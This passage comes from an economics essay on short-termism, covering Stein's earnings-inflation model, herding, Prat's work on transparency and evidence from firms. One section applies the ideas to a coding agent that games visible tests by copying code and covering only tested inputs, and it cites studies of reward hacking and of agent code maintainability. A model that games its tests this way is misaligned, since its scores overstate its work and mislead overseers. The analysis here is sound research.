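The firm pays out each year's earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at the market price $P_t$ and keeps the rest. Stein notes that $\pi$ could also stand for the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell, or reflect a need to issue new shares. The manager maximises

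$$e_t + \pi P_t + (1-\pi)\frac{e_{t+1}}{1+r}.$$

Earnings after next year drop out because this year's borrowing doesn't affect them.

One more dollar of borrowing adds a dollar to the current dividend and $\pi\alpha_0/r$ to what the manager gets from selling shares. It also takes $c'(b)$ from next year's earnings, but the manager bears that loss only on the shares they keep, and a year later. The manager stops borrowing when the gain equals the loss:

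$$1 + \frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c'(b)}{1+r}$$

Rearranging gives Stein's equilibrium condition:

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left[1 + \frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right]$$

If the manager sells no shares, $\pi$ is zero, the right-hand side is $1+r$ and the manager borrows nothing. Now suppose the manager sells one share in twenty, so $\pi = 0.05$, with $r = 0.10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.2$. The right-hand side becomes $(1.10/0.95) \times 1.10 = 1.274$, so the manager turns down hidden projects that return less than about 27%, although the right cut-off is 10%.

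A project that costs $1 now and returns $1.20 next year should go ahead, since its return is worth $1.09 today. But by skipping it, the manager saves the dollar, gains 10 cents from a higher share price, and loses only 95% of $1.09, or $1.04.

Two effects raise the required return. The manager sells some shares before the cost arrives, so the required return would be 15.8% even if investors learned nothing from current earnings ($\alpha_0 = 0$). The effect of earnings on investors' forecasts adds the other 11.6 percentage points.

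| Fraction of shares sold | Required return, $\alpha_0 = 0.05$ | Required return, $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ | Required return, $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 13% | 17% | 26% |
| 5% | 19% | 27% | 51% |
| 10% | 28% | 47% | 96% |

Young technology firms can have high share prices while losing money and investing heavily. Stein argues that this is weak evidence that the stock market does not discourage long-term investment, because a start-up's current earnings reveal little about its future, so $\alpha_0$ is low and cutting investment would hardly help its share price. Mature firms, whose earnings are more informative, may face much more pressure to cut it.

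This also gives firms a reason to keep some investments out of their accounts. In 1980, Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology companies, whose losses did not appear in Analog's reported profits. A 1985 change in accounting standards brought those losses into Analog's reported profits. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. The timing fits the model's prediction, though one company's history can't establish the cause.

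### Why managers inflate earnings that fool nobody

Suppose borrowing $b$ million dollars costs $1.1b + 0.01b^2$ million the next year. In equilibrium, with the same values of $r$, $\pi$ and $\alpha_0$, the manager borrows $8.7 million each year and gives up $10.3 million the year after. Once this is routine, each year's earnings include $8.7 million of new borrowing minus $10.3 million in costs from the previous year's borrowing, so the firm reports $1.6 million less than its natural earnings. Investors know this, add the $1.6 million back and value the firm correctly.

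A manager who stopped borrowing would report $8.7 million less that year. Investors would not see the reason, so they would mistake the shortfall for a drop in natural earnings and value the firm $17.4 million lower. Earnings would recover the next year, but anyone who had already sold would not benefit.

Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither confessed. The manager's equilibrium condition does not depend on how much borrowing investors expect. Borrowing $8.7 million raises the share price by the same amount whether or not investors expect it, so the manager borrows in either case. Everyone would prefer that managers did not borrow and investors did not expect them to, but if investors stopped expecting it, managers would take advantage of them by borrowing.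 The firm therefore wastes about $0.7 million a year in present value.

The comparison is loose in that each prisoner is tempted to betray the other, whereas investors only try to forecast accurately. The manager's difficulty is that they can't prove they have stopped sacrificing real value to improve measured results.

In Stein's model, managers become more short-sighted when they care more about the current share price. Stein was answering the economist Michael Jensen, who argued that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about it. Jensen reasoned that investors in an efficient market see through inflated earnings, so managers who want a high price have no reason to inflate them. In the model, investors see through inflation only on average, by expecting the usual amount. They can't see what any particular manager has done, so a manager who wants a high price still has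 a reason to inflate earnings.

*Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?* (Bebchuk and Levit, 2019) uses a two-period version of the model to show that shareholders who plan to sell soon want the same rules for replacing managers as long-term shareholders do. Shareholders first vote on how easy it should be to replace the manager. Managers who are easier to replace have more reason to inflate first-period profits. But everyone can see the rules, so the share price already reflects the resulting waste by the time short-term shareholders sell. Both groups may accept some waste in exchange for being able to remove a bad manager.

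### Good news about announced projects

Share prices often rise when firms announce new investment. Stein shows that this can happen even if managers hold back investment to please the market, so the rises are not the evidence against such behavior that Jensen took them to be. If managers accept only projects that return at least 27%, each project they announce is better news than one that had to return only 10%.

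Suppose potential projects return anything from 0% to 40%, with every return equally likely. Managers who accept every project returning more than 10% would go ahead with 75 in 100, with an average return of 25%. If they insisted on 27.4%, they would go ahead with only 32, with an average return of 34%. The average announcement would then be worth 22 cents per dollar invested instead of 14, but the firm would create a third less value in total.

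This reply makes the questionable assumption that managers hold announced projects to the same standard as hidden ones. Investors who can see a project are less likely to mistake its cost for poor earnings, so the manager gains less by skipping it. Investors' favorable reaction to announced projects is therefore no evidence about hidden ones, where the model predicts the cuts. Stein warns that ordinary accounting data may also miss the problem, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the spending that accounts record best.

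### When investors can see the spending

The same wish for a high share price can make firms invest too much. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, find that managers underinvest when investors can't see how much the firm invests, and overinvest when investors can see the amount but not how productive the investment is.

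An example, which is not Bebchuk and Stole's own, shows how overinvestment arises. Suppose investing $x$ creates a net value of $6x - x^2/2$ in a strong firm and $4x - x^2/2$ in a weak one. The strong firm should invest 6, for a value of 18, and the weak firm should invest 4, for a value of 8. Managers care equally about today's share price and the eventual value, and investors see $x$ but not whether the firm is strong or weak.

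If strong firms invested 6, a weak firm could copy them. Its shares would trade at 18 although it was really worth 6, and its manager would prefer the average of the two, 12, to the 8 from investing honestly. So a strong firm has to invest 8 to distinguish itself. A weak firm that copied that investment would have a share price of 16 but end up worth nothing, and its manager would average only 8, no more than from investing honestly. The strong firm therefore invests a third more than it should, and its value falls from 18 to 16.

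Whether an agent spends too little or too much depends on what the overseer can see. Managers cut spending that investors can't see, because it lowers the earnings investors use to judge the firm, but they increase spending that investors can see, because it can be a sign of good opportunities.

The direction of the distortion also depends on whether the agent wants a high estimate. *Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance* (Grenadier and Malenko, 2011) studies when a firm chooses to invest if outsiders draw conclusions from its timing. Decision-makers invest too early if they benefit when outsiders think the project will pay well, and too late if that belief hurts them. For instance, a firm that wants to discourage rivals from entering its market might delay a profitable project to make the market look unattractive.

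### Cutting investment to show strength

Hidden cuts to investment can also inform investors if the manager knows something they don't. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, by Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, models a manager who alone knows how long a setback will last. The manager also sees the firm's earnings before investment and secretly decides how much to invest. Investors then see earnings after investment, with random noise added.

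All firms in this model invest less than their managers would choose if investors already knew how long the damage would last. Firms with short-lived damage make larger cuts because they lose less from a given cut. Investing $x$ returns $\sqrt{2\beta x}$, where $\beta$ is higher when the damage is shorter-lived. A firm with $\beta = 8$ does best by investing 4 and getting back 8, and a firm with $\beta = 2$ does best by investing 1 and getting back 2. If each cuts its investment by 1, the first firm's return falls to 6.9, a drop only slightly larger than the 1 it saves. The second firm's return falls to zero, for a net loss of 1.

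Firms with passing damage also tend to have higher earnings before any cut to investment, so investors rightly think better of a firm that reports high earnings, although the noise keeps them from being certain. A manager whose earnings are already high has less need to raise them by cutting investment, so among firms with equally lasting damage, those with higher earnings before investment cut less.

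Stein observes that signalling and signal jamming are both wasteful, but signalling may help investors direct money to better firms, whereas signal jamming gives them no information. In Aghamolla, Fang and Fu's model, the cuts to investment may not always be wasteful. The manager considers the cost of investment only through its effect on the first-period share price. If that price gets less than half the weight, a manager with nothing to signal would invest more than is efficient, so some of the cut would correct this excess.

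Both models predict deeper cuts when investors rely more on reported earnings, so that pattern would not distinguish between the models. Only the signalling model predicts that firms with temporary damage will cut more and that firms with high earnings before investment will cut less.

### A coding agent graded on visible tests

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing visible tests but doesn't grade how easy the code is to maintain. The agent might copy a block of code instead of reorganising it, or handle only the inputs that the tests cover. Its score improves, but whoever changes the code next has more work to do. If the agent's reward depends entirely on the immediate score, $\pi$ is effectively one and Stein's condition sets no limit on borrowing, so the agent would give up any amount of later value for a slightly better score.

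The overseer fits the model less well. A fixed set of tests cannot adjust for shortcuts the way rational investors adjust for inflated earnings, so the agent's score overstates the quality of its work. Good code also often passes the tests as easily as bad code, so the agent has a reason to take less care only if care uses time or computation that it needs to pass the tests. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) includes such a limit by having the agent divide a budget among several dimensions of quality. It also assumes that evaluation does not cover more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, because the work becomes more complex.

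Some evidence suggests that code written by AI agents can pass its tests and still be harder to maintain than human code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed working functions from software projects and had AI agents rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the original tests, then had the same agents carry out a further task on both the agents' code and the human original. Success rates were lower on the agents' code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the gap. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better, and a limited set of tests could easily miss those differences.

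Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, instead trace most of the added difficulty to earlier tasks that the agents had not completed correctly. They gave agents sequences of three real maintenance tasks and ran each later task twice, once on the human developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work, but two-thirds of the time that code already failed tests for earlier tasks. When it passed all of those tests and did not already solve the next task, the disadvantage disappeared.

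In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote faulty code for its first task, then reused the same logic and failed the second. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. The agent had not traded later value for a better score, because its first change had failed the tests that graded it.

Neither team varied what the agents were rewarded for, so both results could come from poor skill as easily as from skimping. A more direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and visible tests, but also reward one copy for how well later tasks go. If Stein's mechanism applies, that copy should write code that is easier to build on, even if both pass the visible tests equally often.

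## How seeing an agent's actions can make it conform

The managers described so far want investors to value a project or a firm highly. Many agents care more about what others think of them personally. A fund manager needs clients to trust their judgement, and an official who hopes for promotion needs the trust of superiors. Economists call this motive *career concerns*. In their models of experts, an able agent is one whose private signal is right more often. No contract ties the agent's pay to results. The overseer judges the agent's ability from whatever it can see, then keeps or replaces the agent.

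When the coding agent wanted the overseer to rate its repair highly, the overseer removed its reason to pander by waiting for the result. Waiting doesn't always work on agents with career concerns, who may ignore their own signals even when the overseer sees every result.

### Copying a colleague

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers with career concerns may copy each other. In its model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able. An able manager's signal carries information about the investment, and a less able manager's signal is noise. The key assumption is that able managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises this by saying that able managers "observe a piece of the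 same truth", while the errors of less able managers have nothing in common.

Suppose half of all managers are able and the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. The first manager invests after a good signal. The second has a bad signal. If employers expected both managers to follow their signals, they would assign these probabilities to the second manager being able:

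| | Second manager proves right | Second manager proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Disagrees with the first | 0.53 | 0.13 |

One good signal and one bad signal cancel out, so the second manager thinks the investment is as likely to be good as bad. Agreeing with the first manager is then worth 0.56 on average and disagreeing only 0.33, so the second manager invests despite their own bad signal.

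A manager is judged most harshly for being wrong alone. In this example, two able managers never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one of them is not able, and the result suggests which one. Two managers who fail together might both be able and have had the same bad luck. Scharfstein and Stein call this effect "sharing the blame."

Employers who understand this will expect the second manager to copy the first, so they will learn nothing from the copying. The second manager's reputation stays at 0.50 whatever happens to the investment, which is still better than the 0.33 that follows from revealing a contrary signal. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe conformity as a way to keep employers uncertain about a manager's ability. They add that if more managers follow, all of them imitate the first, so their signals are wasted. The test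 results of the thousand coding agents are wasted in the same way.

### Which assumption does the work

Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would not herd unless able managers made the same mistakes. If able managers in the example don't share mistakes, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the second manager's reputation is 0.62 after being right and 0.29 after being wrong, whatever the first manager did. Since the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, the second manager gains nothing by copying.

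In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a 2000 comment with the same title as the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this result depends on another of Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions. They had assumed that a signal, taken alone, tells a manager nothing about their own ability, which is true in the symmetric example only if the prior is exactly 50%. If the prior is 55%, the investment still has a 55% chance of being good after two conflicting signals. Copying the first manager is then worth 0.467 to the second, and following their own bad signal is worth 0.434, so the second manager copies even though the managers don't share mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that such copying eventually starts in a long enough line of managers, whatever the prior.

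Some of this copying is harmless. If success gained as much as failure lost, an owner who knew both signals would also make an investment with a 55% chance of success. But suppose a good investment earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1.5 million. The first manager was right to invest, because a good signal alone puts the chance of success at 69%. The second manager still invests, at an average loss of $125,000, because the manager's reputation depends on how often they are right, not on how much money is at stake.

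Shared mistakes do matter if managers have some private idea of their own ability. A confident manager then has a reason to contradict a colleague, because doing so shows confidence. With a 50% prior and the other numbers unchanged, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that, if mistakes are independent, a manager can benefit from contradicting the first when they privately put their own chance of being able above 0.55. If able managers share their mistakes, the threshold rises to 0.67. When a confident manager's estimate lies between those two figures, managers herd only if mistakes are shared. When it lies above both, some managers with little confidence contradict their colleagues when they shouldn't, in order to pass as confident.

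### Seeing the action and seeing the result

Employers in these models see both what each manager chose and how it turned out. Prat asks whether an overseer might do better by not seeing the choice. The idea goes against a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that an employer who can base contracts on everything it observes never loses by observing more. In later work on career concerns, economists found that extra information could make agents work less hard. In Prat's model, effort plays no part, but seeing the agent's choice can lead the agent to ignore useful information.

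The model has two possible states, 1 and 0, and the overseer's prior on state 1 is $p$. The agent receives a signal of 1 or 0, which is more accurate if the agent is able, and then chooses action 1 or 0. The action succeeds if it matches the state. The agent doesn't know its own ability and wants only a good reputation, meaning that the overseer assigns a high probability to its being able. The overseer wants the action to succeed, and also wants to judge the agent accurately so it can decide whether to keep the agent.

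Prat compares two arrangements. When the action is *concealed*, the overseer learns only whether the agent succeeded, much as an investor may see a fund's annual return but not its holdings. When the action is *revealed*, the overseer sees both the action and the result, and so learns which action was right.

When the overseer sees the results but not the actions, the agent can always have reason to act honestly on its signal. If the overseer expects the agent to follow its signal, success improves the agent's reputation and failure damages it. The agent therefore wants to succeed as often as possible, so it follows the signal whenever the signal is good enough to be worth using.

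### An inspector who rejects everything

Prat's example, given here with the original numbers but an invented setting, shows how revealing the action can destroy this. A factory owner employs an inspector who passes or rejects each part. Half of the parts are faulty, and the inspector has a 50% chance of being able. Able inspectors recognise every faulty part but can only guess about sound ones. Less able inspectors guess about every part.

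If the owner expects the inspector to follow the signal, and later finds out whether the part was faulty, the owner's belief that the inspector is able will be:

| | Part was faulty | Part was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector rejected it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Inspector passed it | 0 | 1/2 |

Passing a faulty part proves that the inspector isn't able, because able inspectors never do it. With a sound part, both kinds of inspector are guessing, so the owner learns nothing from whether they pass or reject it. Rejecting a part therefore never harms an inspector's reputation and sometimes helps it. An inspector whose signal indicates that the part is sound has a two-thirds chance of being right, but still protects their reputation better by rejecting it. As a result, inspectors reject every part and are right half the time, and the owner learns nothing about their ability.

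Now suppose the owner finds out only whether each call was right. If the inspector follows the signal, a right call raises the owner's belief that the inspector is able to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for the second figure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument holds either way.) The inspector therefore wants to be right and follows the signal. Able inspectors are right three-quarters of the time and the others half the time, an average of 5/8. By not looking at the decisions, the owner raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/8 and learns something about the inspector.

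Prat's agent chooses what the overseer expects an able agent to choose, whereas managers in Brandenburger and Polak's model choose what investors already think is best. Able inspectors who follow their signals reject 75% of parts and less able ones reject 50%, so rejecting a part makes an inspector look competent even though faulty and sound parts were equally common to begin with.

### When an overseer can safely look

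Prat works out exactly when revealing the action helps. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the accuracy of the signal in each state, averaged over able and less able agents. Let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the extra accuracy of able agents in each state. In this notation, which differs from Prat's, the overseer should reveal the action if and only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-s_0}{s_1}\;\le\;\frac{d_0}{d_1}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s_0}{1-s_1}.$$

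The left-hand inequality ensures that an agent with signal 0 does not gain by choosing action 1. If the state is 1, being right instead of wrong improves the agent's reputation by an amount proportional to $d_1/[s_1(1-s_1)]$. If the state is 0, the improvement is proportional to $d_0/[s_0(1-s_0)]$. An agent with signal 0 puts odds of $p(1-s_1)$ to $(1-p)s_0$ on state 1. The inequality follows from weighting the two improvements by these odds and requiring action 0 to be worth at least as much as action 1. The same steps for an agent with signal 1 give the right-hand inequality.

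If the condition holds, the agent follows its signal even when watched. Its decisions stay as good as they were under concealment, and the overseer learns more about its ability. Prat proves that if the condition fails, the agent's action reveals nothing about its signal in any equilibrium, including those in which the agent randomizes between actions. Both the decisions and the overseer's knowledge of the agent then get worse.

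For the inspector, $d_0$ is zero because ability makes no difference with sound parts. The left-hand side is 2/3, so the condition fails. Prat calculates that able inspectors would need to recognise at least 75% of sound parts, instead of 50%, before the owner could watch without doing harm.

### The two repairs again

Suppose the engineer now judges the coding agent instead of the repair, and eventually sees whether the bug is gone. The engineer still gives A a 70% probability. Half of all agents are able, and their tests are 90% accurate. The other agents' tests are 70% accurate, so the average is still 80%.

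Ability adds the same 20 points whichever repair is right, and average accuracy $s$ is also the same for both. Prat's condition then shrinks to

$$1-s \le p \le s,$$

or 0.2 ≤ 0.7 ≤ 0.8, which holds. It is also the condition for the test to be worth using at all. In this symmetric case, an engineer who sees the results can therefore look at the repairs without making the agent conform. The agent's reputation is 0.56 after a repair that works and 0.25 after one that doesn't, whichever repair it was. An agent whose test has pointed to B expects 0.45 from installing B and 0.37 from installing A.

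The condition can hold even if able agents' advantage differs between the two repairs. With average accuracy at 80% for both, their advantage when B is right must be at least 58% of their advantage when A is right, and no more than 9.3 times as large. Below the lower limit, an agent is tempted to install A even when its test points to B. Above the upper limit, able agents stand out mainly by catching the cases where B is right, which the engineer thinks less likely, so an agent whose test points to A is tempted to install B.

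However, an equal advantage in recognising each option does not by itself prevent conformity. Suppose able agents recognise A 95% of the time when it is right and B 65% of the time, while other agents manage 85% and 55%. Ability adds ten percentage points in both cases. If the prior on A is 75% and the test points to B, B is right with probability 2/3. Yet the agent can expect a reputation of 0.47 from installing A and only 0.44 from installing B. Nearly all agents recognise A when it is right, so missing it is unusual and hurts an agent's reputation much more than the common mistake of missing B. Conformity can thus arise wherever one kind of error looks much worse than the other.

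Prat assumes that agents don't know how able they are. In a longer version of the paper, agents have some idea, and they conform less, but the main results still hold. The model also assumes that agents get their signals without any effort, though the inspector who rejects everything would have no reason to examine the parts. Bar-Isaac (2012), in *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise*, lets the agent work to become better informed. When the overseer can see which project the agent chooses, the agent is pushed towards certain projects, and the effect on its effort varies with how much the success of those projects depends on what the agent knows.

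### Wanting to look afterwards

Before the inspector makes a decision, the factory owner wants it to stay hidden, but afterwards the owner wants to see it. Suppose the inspector trusts a promise of secrecy, follows the signal and makes a wrong decision. The owner now thinks there is a one-third chance that the inspector is able. Looking up the decision would show which mistake the inspector made. If the inspector passed a faulty part, the probability falls to zero, and if the inspector rejected a sound one, it goes back to a half. That would be useful to know before deciding whether to renew the inspector's contract.

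Prat points out that the overseer most wants to look at the agent's actions in the cases where looking does the most damage. When ability shows mostly in one state, the agent's choice reveals a lot about its ability, but an agent that expects the overseer to look will not choose honestly. An inspector who expects the owner to break a promise not to look will reject every part from the start. The owner therefore needs a way of keeping the inspector's individual calls secret that is hard to undo, for instance by having an outside firm check the parts and report only how many calls were right.

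Governments sometimes defend secrecy in similar terms. In its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that advisers who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Prat treats such arguments as consistent with the model, though a politician with something to hide would also have reason to make them.

### The more results, the more openness

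So far the overseer has seen every result. Prat also considers an overseer who sees the result with one probability and the action with another. For each chance of seeing the result, the agent follows its signal until the chance of seeing the action exceeds some limit. That limit stays the same or rises as results become easier to see, because an agent that conforms against its evidence is likely to fail, and only the fear of a visible failure deters it.

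The table gives the limits for the two examples, assuming that the overseer's chance of seeing one thing doesn't depend on whether it sees the other. The calculation follows Prat's model, but the figures are not in the paper.

| Share of results seen | Share of repairs the engineer can safely see | Share of decisions the factory owner can safely see |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 3% |
| 25% | 32% | 8% |
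| 50% | 97% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 29% |

The engineer can safely look at every repair if results arrive at least 51% of the time. The threshold was the same when the coding agent wanted a high estimate of its repair. The two motives lead to the same choices when ability helps equally with both repairs, because the agent's reputation for ability then improves exactly to the extent that the engineer thinks it was right. The factory owner can never safely look at more than two decisions in seven, even with full knowledge of the results. In both examples, an overseer who sees no results, such as a developer who trains a model on approval alone, can't safely look at any choices.

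Prat compares only equilibria in which the agent always follows its signal with ones in which it never does, so these limits might be a little too strict if agents sometimes randomize between the two. In practice, an overseer should not see a decision long before its consequences. Prat notes that more than thirty countries with open-government laws allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. In Sweden, citizens gain a right to information about a public decision only when the government implements it.

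### When one mistake costs more than another

In Prat's model, letting the overseer see results always helps. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that this depends on both kinds of mistake being equally harmful. This visibility encourages an expert to choose whichever action is most likely to be right, which may be a bad choice if being wrong about it would do great harm.

The two repairs can illustrate their point. Suppose that wrongly installing B gives the engineer three extra hours of work, and wrongly installing A gives one. Even after a test that points to B, the engineer would rather have A, because a 37% chance of losing three hours is worse than a 63% chance of losing one. If the engineer sees only the repair and never the result, an agent that wants to look competent always installs A, and the average loss is 0.30 hours. If the engineer also sees the result,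 the agent stops conforming and follows its test. It then picks the right repair 80% of the time instead of 70%, but the engineer is worse off in this case, with an average loss of 0.48 hours, because most of the agent's mistakes are now wrongly installing B.

Fox and Van Weelden also find that when an overseer's prior is strong enough that it begins almost sure of the right answer, it should never see both the action and its consequences. It should see only the consequences if seeing them helps at all, and only the action otherwise. This conclusion is stronger than Prat's, which leaves many cases where seeing both is best. However, an overseer that is already almost sure of the right answer may have little need of an expert.

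An overseer who wants to use these findings must therefore know which mistakes do the most harm and what ability looks like. Hiding the results from a career-minded agent makes sense only if the agent will conform to the action the overseer would choose anyway.

### When the agent also carries out the decision

In Liu's *Motivating Careerists*, officials must work on the reforms they choose. Each official privately knows whether a reform is sound. An unsound reform always fails, and a sound one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort. Officials want to seem loyal rather than clever, because their superior wants to keep the aligned ones. Aligned officials share the superior's wish for successful reform, while misaligned ones dislike any reform.

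Liu assumes that the superior always sees whether the official launched a reform, since officials can hardly hide one. Prat's remedy of showing the result without the action therefore can't work here, because a success or a failure reveals that there was a reform. The superior always does worst without seeing outcomes, so the remaining choice is whether to see the effort behind them too.

Some numbers help here. They fit Liu's assumptions but are not from the paper. Suppose half of officials are aligned and half of possible reforms are sound. Success is worth 1 to the superior and to aligned officials, and failure costs them 1. Any reform costs a misaligned official 1. Keeping the job is worth 5 to everyone, and effort $e$ costs the official $5e^2$. Liu's equilibria then give these results, leaving aside any benefit from keeping the right officials:

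| The superior sees | What officials do | Average value to the superior |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | All launch reforms. Only aligned officials with sound reforms make any effort, at 20% | −0.90 |
| The decision and the outcome | All launch sound reforms and no others. Effort is 70% if aligned, 50% if not | 0.10 |
| Everything, better equilibrium | Only aligned officials with sound reforms launch them, at 89% effort | 0.20 |
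| Everything, worse equilibria | All launch reforms, sound or not, at the same effort, somewhere from 20% to 89% | −0.80 to −0.11 |

When officials know their superior sees only the decision, they launch reforms to look loyal and then neglect them. Liu connects this with "face innovation" in China, where local officials start showy reforms to appear progressive.

If a superior keeps only the officials who succeed, even misaligned officials put effort into sound reforms. But the superior also replaces officials who rightly leave an unsound reform alone, because sparing them would give misaligned officials an excuse to do nothing.

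If the superior also sees effort, aligned officials in the better equilibrium work so hard that a misaligned official would rather lose the job than imitate them. At 89% effort, a misaligned official loses about 4 from the work and 1 from the unwanted reform, which together equal the full value of keeping the job. But the officials may instead all settle on the same level of effort, even on reforms they know will fail, because anyone who did less would look disloyal. The superior then sees everyone working hard and can't tell from it who is aligned or which reforms were worth attempting.

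Liu finds that neither seeing everything nor seeing only decisions and outcomes is always better. Full visibility is better if identifying aligned officials matters enough and the better equilibrium prevails. A superior who can't predict the equilibrium takes a considerable risk by watching officials' effort. In the example, seeing effort adds at most 0.10, but it loses at least 0.21 if officials settle on the common display.

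## Evidence from firms, committees and laboratory experiments

To catch an agent pandering, a researcher would have to know which action the agent's own information favoured, and this is rarely recorded outside the laboratory. A manager who drops a project because investors dislike it may be protecting the share price, or may have learned from their reaction that the project was bad. Researchers who study firms therefore look for cases where managers' concern for the share price changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of their projects.

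### What finance chiefs admit

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. If the quarter's earnings looked likely to miss their target, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% said they would change their accounting assumptions. Managers in Stein's model make the same trade, giving up real value to improve reported earnings.

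In one question, only the firm's earnings varied. The firm's cost of capital was 12%, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. A project with the same risk as the firm offered a 16% return but would lower that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
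| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

In Stein's model, 10 cents of earnings adds the same amount to the share price wherever the firm stands, so managers would treat all four cases alike. The 21-point drop at the analysts' forecast suggests that managers particularly fear a near miss. Graham and colleagues' explanation is that investors believe most firms can find an extra cent or two when they need it, so they suspect hidden problems at a firm that falls just short. Because investors assume that every firm finds the extra cents, managers have to find them too.

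But the share price may not be the only reason. The survey also included 46 private firms, which have no share price. Of these, 86% would cut discretionary spending, and their average chance of going ahead with the project fell from 79% to 63% at the forecast, not much less than the fall at listed firms. The group is small, and its members may have imagined themselves running a listed company. But they may also face similar pressure from owners or lenders.

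Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and people don't always do what they say they would. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, since most managers don't like to admit that they destroy value. They also acknowledge that some executives may have repeated what they learned at business school.

### Listed and private firms

If the stock market makes managers short-sighted, private firms should invest differently from listed ones. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) matched 2,595 listed US firms with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2011. On average, the private firms invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed firms 3.7%. Private firms also responded more to new opportunities, measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by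 ten percentage points, private firms increased investment by about 1.2% of assets and listed firms by about 0.3%.

Listed firms responded less to opportunities than private firms did. This gap disappeared where share prices did not react to earnings news, and it grew as prices reacted more. Stein's model predicts this, because managers gain nothing by inflating earnings that investors ignore. But the largest tenth of listed firms responded even more than the private firms did. The data on private firms also left out research spending, which managers may find especially tempting to cut.

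Other studies reach the opposite conclusion. *The Long and the Short of It* uses tax returns from a representative sample of US companies and finds that listed firms invest more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Bogachek, Bonacchi and Zarowin (2026) find that listed firms in Europe also invest more, and respond more to opportunities. They attribute the earlier American result to selection bias in Sageworks, the database from which Asker and colleagues took their private firms. *Are publicly listed companies more short-termist?*, a government-commissioned study by Frontier Economics, finds no evidence of short-termism in about a million yearly observations of UK firms, drawn largely from tax records.

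Asker and colleagues followed firms that joined the stock market without raising new money, and found that they invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards. This is better evidence than their other results, which depend on comparing listed firms with the private firms in Sageworks. However, owners choose when to list, and may do so just as their best opportunities run out.

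A stock market listing also makes it cheaper to raise capital, which should increase investment. Listed firms could therefore invest more than private ones overall and still turn down good projects to protect their earnings. Comparing listed firms with each other avoids this problem. INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a study of US listed firms in which those under more short-term financial pressure tended to produce fewer breakthrough innovations. However, those firms may have run out of ideas before the pressure began.

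### When executives are about to sell

Stein's model predicts that managers will sacrifice more future earnings when they plan to sell more of their shares. Planned sales are hard to observe, and actual sales can be misleading, because a manager with bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, instead looked at the dates when chief executives' shares and options vest, which frees the executives to sell or exercise them. Boards mostly set these dates years in advance.

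The sample covers 26,724 quarters of individual chief executives' tenures, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Investment growth was also lower by 0.2% of total assets a year, or about $1.8 million at the median firm. That reduction equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

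The executives' later actions also fit the model. Firms were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when shares vested, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after the guidance came out. In those quarters, firms were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly, but not more likely to beat them by a wide margin.

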